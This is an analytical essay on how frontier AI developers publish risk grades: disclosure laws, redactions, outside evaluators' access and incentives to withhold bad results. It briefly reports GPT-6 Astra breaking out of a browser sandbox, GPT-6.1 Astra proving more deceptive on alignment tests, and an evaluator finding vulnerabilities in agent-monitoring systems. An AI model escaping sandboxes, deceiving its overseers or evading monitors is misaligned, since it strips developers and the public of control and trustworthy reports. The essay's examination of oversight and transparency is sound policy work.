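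The requirement to say what would change the developer's assessment is probably the hardest to meet. Anthropic met it with its two marks for Claude Opus 4's virology tasks, but not in its decision on Claude Mythos 5.2 and CB-2. OpenAI met it with its marks for GPT-6 Astra's biology tests, although readers also needed its comments on saturation to interpret the scores.

A similar requirement to report disagreement would have been useful for Anthropic's February grade for automated research. Readers could have judged the follow-up for themselves if they had seen both the first and the final answers from the employee survey.

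A developer can fully describe a bad test, so a complete STREAM report does not prove that a grade is sound. STREAM also covers only what a model can do, whereas a risk grade depends on safeguards too. A perfect STREAM report on Claude's knowledge of biology in February 2026 would not have shown that the filters were off on the contractor platforms. For a risk grade, developers would need to report similar details about safeguards, such as what share of traffic the filters cover and when someone last checked that they were running.

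### Dates and corrections

A grade describes the danger over a period that usually ends before publication. Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. Mowshowitz thought a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but had become quite long. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% in 30 days. Anthropic may then wait up to six months before its next report, so the evidence behind a grade could be about seven months old before a new report replaces it. Printing the period's end date next to the grade would show readers how old the evidence is.

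In its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) based the assessment largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025, when it sent the main draft to reviewers. After they commented, it focused its edits on clarifying the situation as of that date rather than introducing new safeguards, so the reviewers and the public judged the same set of facts. If Anthropic had kept adding safeguards to the text, the final grade could have reflected measures that the reviewers never assessed.

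When a published grade changes, readers need to know whether the developer has fixed a mistake in the document, learned something about the past, or assessed new models. Anthropic fixed a mistake of this kind in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The executive summary originally gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" and recorded the date, both wordings and the reason in a list of changes at the front. Without that entry, readers could have mistaken the correction for a new, more favourable assessment.

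The filter failure called for a different kind of revision because it changed Anthropic's view of an earlier period. The August report covers the failure, but ai.rud.is described the resulting grade change as quiet and retroactive. The table in the February report will still show only "very low but not negligible" unless Anthropic adds a note. A useful note would give the new grade, the months it applies to and the cause. It would also leave the old grade visible, since a record of past errors helps readers decide how much to trust the next grade.

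A developer can also change the meaning of a grade without changing its name. Anthropic rewrote its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons between the two reports. According to iXBT, the weapons threshold had covered models that significantly help attackers, and it now covers only those that can functionally replace scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz considered replacing expertise a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic would ignore other ways a model could help. A model might meet the old threshold but not the new one, so an unchanged grade does not show that the risk has stayed the same. Anthropic would have to grade the same models under both definitions to make the two reports comparable.

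## What must developers publish, and what may they withhold?

Anthropic wrote a public version of its August risk report and a private one that METR could read. In the public version, it stated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

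Anthropic could have published this doubt without revealing how it trains its models or helping an attacker. Other details, such as the steps of a successful attack, are dangerous to publish. The laws on AI reporting only roughly separate harmless disclosures from harmful ones. They require developers to disclose their risk assessments, usually in summary, but let them remove what would endanger the public or expose a trade secret.

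### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

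SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets and assesses its thresholds. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put these summaries in a system card. For models it uses internally, it sends risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and the public has no right to request them. SB 53 alone would therefore not have required Anthropic to publish a grade for Model 2, which it had not released.

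SB 53 does not specify which grade to give when a result is inconclusive. It requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so any rule for inconclusive results has to come from the framework. If a framework promises stronger safeguards for any model the developer cannot show to be safe, the developer is legally required to apply them.

That gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a criticism by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic supplemented its Responsible Scaling Policy with a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal use. A company can defend having two documents, because it may want to describe ambitions it would not accept as legal obligations. But readers then need to know which document a grade comes from to tell what the company must do about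 it.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A developer that wrote "we concluded that the model is below the threshold, but two of our four tests were inconclusive" would probably be protected even if its conclusion turned out to be wrong. Leaving out the inconclusive tests would be legally riskier.

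The ban probably would not apply to Anthropic's statement about the factor of two. Faster AI research is not among the harms that the law lists, and the company's central estimate was below two. A regulator would have to show that leaving out the uncertainty made the statement materially misleading about a catastrophe or about compliance with the framework, which would be difficult. A published grade can therefore be lawful even if it omits uncertainty that readers would want to know about.

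Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If a company discloses that it removed "two paragraphs on elicitation, for public safety", readers know what is missing from the argument for an uncertain grade, and the state's attorney general could later ask to see the removed text.

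### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and following the Code of Practice is a standard way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, developers give a regulator the full assessment and the public a summary. The developer must send the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margins it used, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. It has to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. In the summary,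 it describes the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, and can leave out sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken the safeguards.

The Code deals with inconclusive results more directly than SB 53 does. Developers must define measurable risk tiers and add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for several kinds of uncertainty:

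- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The testers may not have got the best performance out of it, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- People or models may get around the safeguards or switch them off.

If the risk is not acceptable with the margin included, the developer must reduce it before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards or delaying the release. This means the developer has to show that a lower grade is justified, as Anthropic's policy required in 2025.

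However, the Code does not say how large the margin should be. In the earlier example, the threshold was set at tasks that take an expert 40 hours. A developer that allowed for nine months of progress would act at about 11 hours, while one that also allowed for a twofold measurement error would act at about 5 hours. If both tested a model that could do eight-hour tasks, only the first would find the risk acceptable. Each could argue that its margin was appropriate, and a public summary might not contain enough detail for anyone outside the AI Office to compare the two margins.

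### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature's original bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer with inconclusive tests would have had to decide whether the remaining doubt was itself unreasonable. Later amendments dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Both laws require developers to publish frameworks and disclosures about their models. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

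According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. They must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own rule for an inconclusive test. But a compliance audit doesn't cover whether the rule was a good one, so a company with a lax framework could pass.

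| Law or code | What the public gets | What only the authorities get | What happens after an inconclusive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; summaries of assessments and results at release | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | The developer follows its own framework and must not mislead |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full model report | The developer adds a safety margin and proceeds only if the risk is still acceptable |
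| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Framework; disclosures similar to California's | Incident reports within 72 hours | Much as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework | Not specified here | The developer follows its own framework, and an annual audit checks its compliance |

No comparable federal statute existed in October 2026, only proposals. One was a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that had leaked. According to Mowshowitz, it was a variation on another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he doubted passing it was better than passing nothing. If Congress enacted such a law, the duties in California, New York and Illinois could change quickly.

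Leading AI companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement from September 2026. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord does not specify how evaluators should work or what they may publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express.

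### What a report can give away

Developers have safety reasons as well as commercial ones for withholding detail. One is the risk of an information hazard, which is true information that could help someone do harm. A complete account of how GPT-6 Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox, for example, would include a working attack on that browser. Another is the risk of an attention hazard, which arises when a report draws people's attention to a danger they might otherwise have overlooked, even if it contains no instructions. A headline about a model being unusually good at virology might create this hazard.

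Information hazards last longer in some fields than in others. A software company can fix the flaw that Astra exploited, which makes the account much less dangerous, though computers without the update remain exposed. If a test reveals that a model can explain a difficult step in making a virus, the description of that step may stay dangerous for decades, because there is no comparable fix for human biology.

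A rough calculation shows when an attention hazard matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people would try to misuse a model in a year, and each would have a 1% chance of success without safeguards and 0.2% with them. If announcing a high grade raised the number of people trying to 150, the expected number of successful attacks would be:

| What the developer does | Expected successful attacks |
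|---|---|
| No safeguards, no announcement | 1.0 |
| Safeguards, no announcement | 0.2 |
| Safeguards and announcement | 0.3 |

The announcement adds 0.1 attacks compared with using safeguards without announcing anything. The warning would offset this increase if it led defenders to prepare, and their preparations stopped at least a third of the attacks that got past the safeguards. That is plausible in cybersecurity, where companies can install updates, but harder in biology. Even without an announcement, safeguards rarely stay secret, because users notice when a model stops answering questions about viruses.

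The size of the hazard also depends on who can use the model. Attackers could do little with OpenAI's August statement about Astra because the model was still unreleased. If a developer has already published a model's weights, anyone who reads such a statement can download the model and try to misuse it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed sorting information from AI biological safety evaluations by who may see it (*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*, 2025). Under the proposal, information should be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that this will not create an information or attention hazard.

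| Who may see it | What they may see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main findings, overall risk level and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and results, and the techniques that improved the model's performance |
| Those responsible for safeguards, mainly the developer and some government agencies | Specific weaknesses that someone could exploit, training data and private test questions |

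These defaults can change depending on the results. Developers can usually publish a general finding, but not one that confirms a new biological threat. They can share a model's weakness with a wider audience once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. For the most severe threats, the Forum would keep the full threat model mostly private even within trusted networks.

The principle is harder to apply to the methods behind a grade than to a finished recipe for harm. Many experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to describe their elicitation techniques publicly, since a score means little without that information. Others feared that the descriptions would show attackers how to get more out of the same model. The Forum put the details in the trusted tier and suggested that developers could still publish general principles or the number of hours they spent on elicitation.

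That compromise makes low grades harder to check, because the public cannot judge from a number of hours whether the testers tried as hard as an attacker would. Some of the Forum's experts therefore wanted more openness in every category when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Attackers have less to learn if the claim is right, and outsiders have a chance to find the mistake if it is wrong, although attackers might find it too.

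For a model that has crossed a threshold, by contrast, the advice is that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and share only high-level information, such as the overall risk level. OpenAI's statement of 7 August about Astra followed this pattern by disclosing the possible grade but no scores. OpenAI published more when it confirmed the grade in September, including how long each attack had taken, which helps readers judge Astra's ability without telling them how to carry out the attacks.

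The Forum recommends hiding a model's identity when the results could significantly increase biological risk, unless the model is already public. A large developer cannot follow this advice at release, because SB 53 requires it to publish results for each new frontier model. The developer may redact passages to protect public safety, but it must say so.

### Caution about capability and caution about information

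When a result is inconclusive, caution about capability conflicts with caution about information. A developer that is cautious about capability gives the high grade unless it can rule it out. If it also refused to publish anything unless it was confident that publishing was safe, it could withhold the warning that the first rule called for.

Developers can follow both rules by applying them to different parts of a report. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of meeting a threshold, and a full description of the tests has a 20% chance of helping an attacker. If the cut-off for each is 10%, the developer should give the high grade and withhold the full description. It can still publish details that wouldn't teach anyone how to make a weapon: the threshold, the grade, the date of the evidence, the safeguards, and whether it has shown that the model meets the threshold or merely cannot rule it out.

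Hiding the grade as well would often achieve little, because the amount of detail in a report can reveal it. Suppose 30% of models meet a threshold, and developers publish detailed methods for 90% of the models below it and 20% of those that meet it. A reader who sees a report with few details should raise their estimate of the chance that the model meets the threshold from 30% to 77%. A reader who sees a detailed report should lower it to 9%. An attacker could make the same inference, while officials and users who did not think of it would get no warning.

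The main weakness of publishing a grade without its method is that outsiders cannot check the grade. A developer with strong evidence that is too dangerous to publish and a developer with hardly any evidence could release the same statement. Even a sincere report that the tests were "inconclusive" could mean that four good tests disagreed or that the company ran one poor test. Readers may therefore discount such grades and ignore a warning that is backed by strong evidence.

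A developer can reduce this problem by showing the evidence to people it trusts. *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (2025), a preliminary METR paper, considers several ways to do this. METR's *Featured Research* page describes the paper as a set of areas for transparency and technical questions that developers could answer. According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, the options include sharing with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Disclosure may also leak competitive information and may give developers a reason not to look for risks, according to the same summary.

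The second drawback is especially serious for uncertain grades. A company that must publish whatever it finds can avoid bad results by running fewer or easier tests. Fear of lawsuits could have a similar effect. Limited sharing weakens this incentive because fewer people see an embarrassing result, but the incentive remains. Requiring developers to run certain tests and describe how hard they tried, whatever the outcome, would address it more directly.

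### Vetoes and redactions

An outside evaluator who has seen the secret evidence can tell readers whether it supports the grade, but this is useful only if the evaluator can publish an unwelcome answer. The terms for METR's work have varied a lot, even within 2026.

| Work | The company's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report on AI agents at four companies, covering February and March 2026 | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could use | METR said that, except where noted, it had left out nothing else important to its conclusions |
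| Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact confidential information | METR and Redwood Research changed structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment grade, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
| Study of faster AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

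Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed at the top of their October review that Anthropic had a veto and had redacted nothing. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new terms for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

A veto does damage mainly by keeping reviews from being published. Suppose, again with invented figures, that readers believe a grade has an 80% chance of being sound, and that a reviewer would endorse 90% of sound grades and 40% of unsound ones. An endorsement should raise the readers' estimate to 90%. A critical review should lower it to 40%, but if the developer quietly vetoes that review, the estimate stays at 80%.

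A veto also allows a developer to publish only a favourable review. If it commissioned three independent reviews and published one that endorsed the grade, it could find an endorsement for 99.9% of sound grades and 78% of unsound ones. The published endorsement would raise readers' estimate that the grade is sound to only 84%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this with METR. But readers cannot rule it out for any evaluator whose unpublished work stays secret, so it helps if a developer announces each review when it begins.

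The problem is different in METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that progress at the company has sped up considerably. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers cannot see most of the key evidence behind them. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some were difficult even to describe without revealing what they covered.

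METR dealt with this by listing the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Readers could have relied on METR to report clear evidence accurately, but other experts might have interpreted this ambiguous evidence differently, and they can't see it. In the accompanying review of Anthropic's grade for automated research, METR says that it describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

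Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

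His argument is plausible, because a technique that speeds up one company's research could speed up another's. But it would also justify withholding anything that gives Anthropic a lead over its competitors. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted evidence the company would have withheld for safety alone. It would help readers if an evaluator who has read the passages said which ones are dangerous and which are only commercially valuable.

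Anthropic had broader powers over the October review than over the November study, yet it removed nothing from the review. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal risk report, while METR's November study drew on sensitive data such as scores for unreleased models. An evaluator with better access can report more, including more that the company may want to redact. A statement that nothing was redacted may therefore mean only that the evaluator saw little sensitive information, so readers need to know what access the evaluator had before they treat the statement as reassuring.

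Anthropic also gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Comparing the drafts is a good way to check redactions, because the evaluator can judge whether the public version gives a fair impression of the full one. The August report's two statements about the factor of two show why someone should make that comparison.

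### Anthropic's new terms for evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains why the company wants outsiders to review evidence that it will not publish. Some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic plans to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

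Under the new terms, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions only in "narrow, predefined categories", and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. The November study was not part of this arrangement, and McCandlish described it as separate work that had begun well before.

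Other evaluators have less freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

| Access | May the evaluator publish without approval? |
|---|---|
| Narrow investigations | No |
| More information | Yes, subject to redactions that it can challenge publicly |
| Similar to an employee's (METR) | Yes, on similar terms |

SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, is on the lowest level, so the public gets the weakest assurance on the subject it can least check for itself. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review. The chapter contains the most dangerous information, which is a reason for caution, but a right to redact hazardous passages would be enough to address that. A right of approval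 also covers the reviewer's conclusions.

According to the Reuters investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly changed.

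Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said it left conclusions to the evaluators it already knew but reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve full texts and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common between businesses, but here the confidential information may be the evidence that a model is dangerous.

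Evaluators can also censor themselves, even when the developer has no veto. After the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that a wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they had planned to spend two days there and needed six, over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

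METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated story, METR said its report on Anthropic would describe its scope, access and other limitations. Private interviews matter when grades are uncertain because staff may speak more openly about their doubts when their employer is not present.

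### Four ways to disclose an embedded assessment

In what Charnock and colleagues call an "embedded assessment", independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. The safeguards part of a risk grade depends on systems like these, which an evaluator cannot test properly by sending questions to a model from outside.

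Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of public disclosure:

- **No information.** Readers do not even learn that a review took place, so the developer can drop an unfavourable one without anyone noticing.
- **A statement that the review occurred.** Readers can ask why no findings followed, but cannot learn anything about the grade itself.
- **A summary report.** Readers learn the evaluator's conclusion and have to take the reasoning largely on trust.
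- **A detailed report.** Other experts can examine the evidence, apart from any redactions.

They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Each should cover the scope of the assessment, the findings and supporting evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not yet acted on. The developer would read the report before publication and could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also say whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. The developer would then publish a response saying which recommendations it will adopt.

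METR already followed part of this recommendation in its November study, where it told readers that the redactions were material and described them where it could. But Anthropic's right to redact was too broad, since it could remove any non-public information. The October terms are closer to the recommendation, though their value will depend on how Anthropic interprets its "narrow" categories. A category as broad as "information that could help competitors" would let Anthropic redact nearly everything it removed in November.

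Detailed reports carry risks because evaluators working inside a company come across secrets, which a court could order them to disclose. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and requiring a waiting period before they work for a competitor. These measures protect intellectual property without restricting the findings. Supervision needs care, though, because evaluators could not hold private interviews if a company employee sat in on every conversation.

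Some evidence will still be too sensitive for any public report. Charnock and colleagues propose sending serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board or a similar oversight body, and particularly serious ones to a government body if the company's governance has failed to deal with them. Government staff could also read the redacted passages and judge whether the redactions were justified. The AI Office can already compare a developer's full model report with its public summary.

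## What do developers gain and lose by publishing a high grade?

Developers set their own thresholds, interpret their own tests and largely decide how much doubt to admit. Their choices depend partly on how a high grade would affect their business. A high grade requires them to spend time and money, but it also shows customers that the model is unusually capable.

### Costs and gains

The most certain burden of publishing a high grade is the work of building safeguards. But much of the work Anthropic did to protect Claude Opus 4 also protected later models, so only part of it should be attributed to Opus 4's precautionary grade.

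Delaying a release can cost a developer more. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, although the Hugging Face break-in caused part of the delay. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. The case shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a major release over a safety assessment, although the stated reason was not a high capability grade. Releasing a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day probably limited the commercial damage.

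There is less evidence that a high grade drives customers away. Mowshowitz mentions the relatively low adoption of Claude Fable 5 as a reason Anthropic might not want to release Model 2. But he doesn't connect the low adoption to a grade, and price or competing models could explain it just as well.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the state's main duties. A lawsuit after a disaster could cost far more, and a plaintiff could use a published high grade to show that the developer knew of the danger. But a developer that had hidden the same finding would probably do worse in court if it came out, so silence protects a company only if the evidence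 stays secret or was never gathered.

A disclosure can also attract unwelcome attention. After Anthropic revealed Model 2, Axios quoted an AI analyst, ChrisGPT, who argued that the company would probably pull ahead if it kept developing while its competitors slowed. Regulators read the same documents, but OpenAI's Critical grade came within weeks of a serious incident, so it is hard to tell how much scrutiny a grade adds.

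Candour can also earn trust. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports. The August report disclosed the failure of the biological filters and several other mistakes, but he still called it a "moderately positive update", provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to reveal them all. He is only one reader, though he worked through all 186 pages.

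Trust may also bring in money. During a controversy over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, Gizmodo described Anthropic as earning record revenue after successfully marketing itself as a company that wants to protect the world from mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This example didn't involve risk grades, but it suggests that a reputation for restraint need not hurt sales.

A broader measure suggests that the commercial reward for openness is limited. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues think big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little incentive to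 be highly transparent. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, partly because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies that scored low.

A high grade can also help protect a developer legally. If the developer warned its users and switched on safeguards, it can argue after an accident that it took reasonable care. This gives a cautious company a reason to choose the high grade when its tests are inconclusive, even if it thinks the model is probably below the threshold.

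### Are alarming disclosures marketing?

Critics suspect that developers announce dangers to advertise their models. A Critical grade in cybersecurity is a strong endorsement for customers who want a model that is good at finding software flaws. The developer chooses when to announce the grade, and outsiders cannot test an unreleased model. A precautionary grade also doesn't require proof that the model has the capability. Sam Altman wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to hit "high", which presented the capability as established when OpenAI had only been unable to rule it out.

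A developer can gain attention by warning of a danger that does not materialise. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse, and the decision brought the model worldwide publicity. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere.

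The marketing explanation fits some disclosures much better than others. It doesn't explain why Anthropic revealed that its biological filters had failed, which makes the company look careless without making its models look powerful. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 below CB-2, or why its public estimate of how much AI speeds up its research was more modest than its private one, since a company trying to exaggerate its models' power would have done the opposite.

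The charge is more plausible in cybersecurity, because many customers will pay for cybersecurity ability, whereas very few legitimate customers want help with a new biological weapon. But OpenAI blocked most of that ability in the version it released. The grade may have been good publicity, but it also had substantial evidence behind it, since both OpenAI's own trials and Irregular's tests had shown that Astra could attack real software.

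Readers should discount a high grade, but not ignore it, when the developer has a commercial motive for publishing it. In an invented example, 30% of models meet a threshold. An honest developer gives a high grade to 90% of the models that meet it and 10% of those that don't, so its high grade raises the chance that a model meets the threshold from 30% to 79%. A developer that likes the publicity gives a high grade to 95% of the models that meet the threshold and 60% of those that don't, so its high grade raises the chance only to 40%. Outside test results matter much more for the second developer because its high grade is much weaker evidence.

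### When silence is bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller that can stay silent but cannot lie. If buyers know that the seller has evidence about its product, they should take silence as a bad sign.

Suppose developers' models have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every developer knows its own score. If all stayed silent, outsiders would assume each model had the average score, 0.5. Any developer with a score above 0.5 would then publish it. The silent developers would now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This would continue until everyone had disclosed except, perhaps, the developer with the worst possible score.

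Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this process stops early if some firms may have no evidence. Outsiders cannot then tell a firm with nothing to report from one that is hiding a bad result. Let q be the share of developers that hold evidence and x the score below which they stay silent. The silent group contains the developers without evidence, a share of 1 − q with an average score of 0.5, and those hiding a low score, a share of qx with an average of x/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off gains nothing by speaking, so its score must equal the average of the silent group:

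x = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + qx × x/2] / [(1 − q) + qx]

The solution is x = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Share of developers with evidence | They stay silent below | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Wider testing exposes developers with middling scores first, but it doesn't reduce the number that hide results until nearly everyone has evidence. The share of all developers hiding results is about 21% when half have evidence and about 22% when 90% do, because more developers have results to hide. Those hiding results at 90% have worse scores, averaging 0.12 compared with 0.21 at 50%.

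An AI developer can use an inconclusive test, just as it can use a lack of evidence, as an excuse for not publishing a clear grade. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish a company whose trial was too small or whose benchmark was saturated from one that found something worrying and described it vaguely. Better tests would give developers fewer inconclusive results to use as an excuse.

Developers have a reason not to improve their tests. If outsiders know how often a developer tests, their estimates of its safety average 0.5 over all possible results, because good and bad results balance out. Being known to test well therefore doesn't improve the developer's reputation on average, but a bad result may force it to pay for safeguards. If a score below 0.3 led to a loss of 0.2 on the same scale, the developer would lose 0.06 on average by testing, not counting the price of the test.

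Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that requiring firms to publish every test result can discourage them from testing. When publication is voluntary, a firm has a reason to test because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. When publication is required, outsiders can assume that a silent firm never tested, so the firm can skip the test without seeming to hide a bad result. A law that requires publication therefore works better if it also requires testing.

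The theory leaves out some reasons why developers test and disclose. They need to know what their models can do to improve them and avoid disasters. Some of their audiences also want powerful models more than safe ones, so a dangerous capability isn't bad news to everyone. And some silence isn't strategic. When the transparency index's researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. They had been willing to publish this information but apparently had seen no reason to.

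Evidence from other industries suggests that disclosure is usually incomplete. Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s (*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, 2000). Low-fat dressings already had labels, but most of the fattier ones did not. Once every bottle had a label, the fattiest dressings lost market share. Shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, although the simple theory predicts that they would.

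Film studios have profited from similar trust. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 widely released films and found that those that studios kept from critics until release earned 10% to 30% more in the United States than their quality would have predicted. Fans were also more disappointed by them. Some cinemagoers seem not to have taken the missing reviews as a warning. Officials and security teams who read AI grades are probably more suspicious than people choosing a film, but members of the public who see only a headline may not be.

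### The changing CB-2 threshold

Developers can also avoid a high grade by changing the threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers create novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. That decision is hard to reconcile with the threshold's older wording.

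Anthropic's August risk report used a narrower definition, in which a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in the report that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold.

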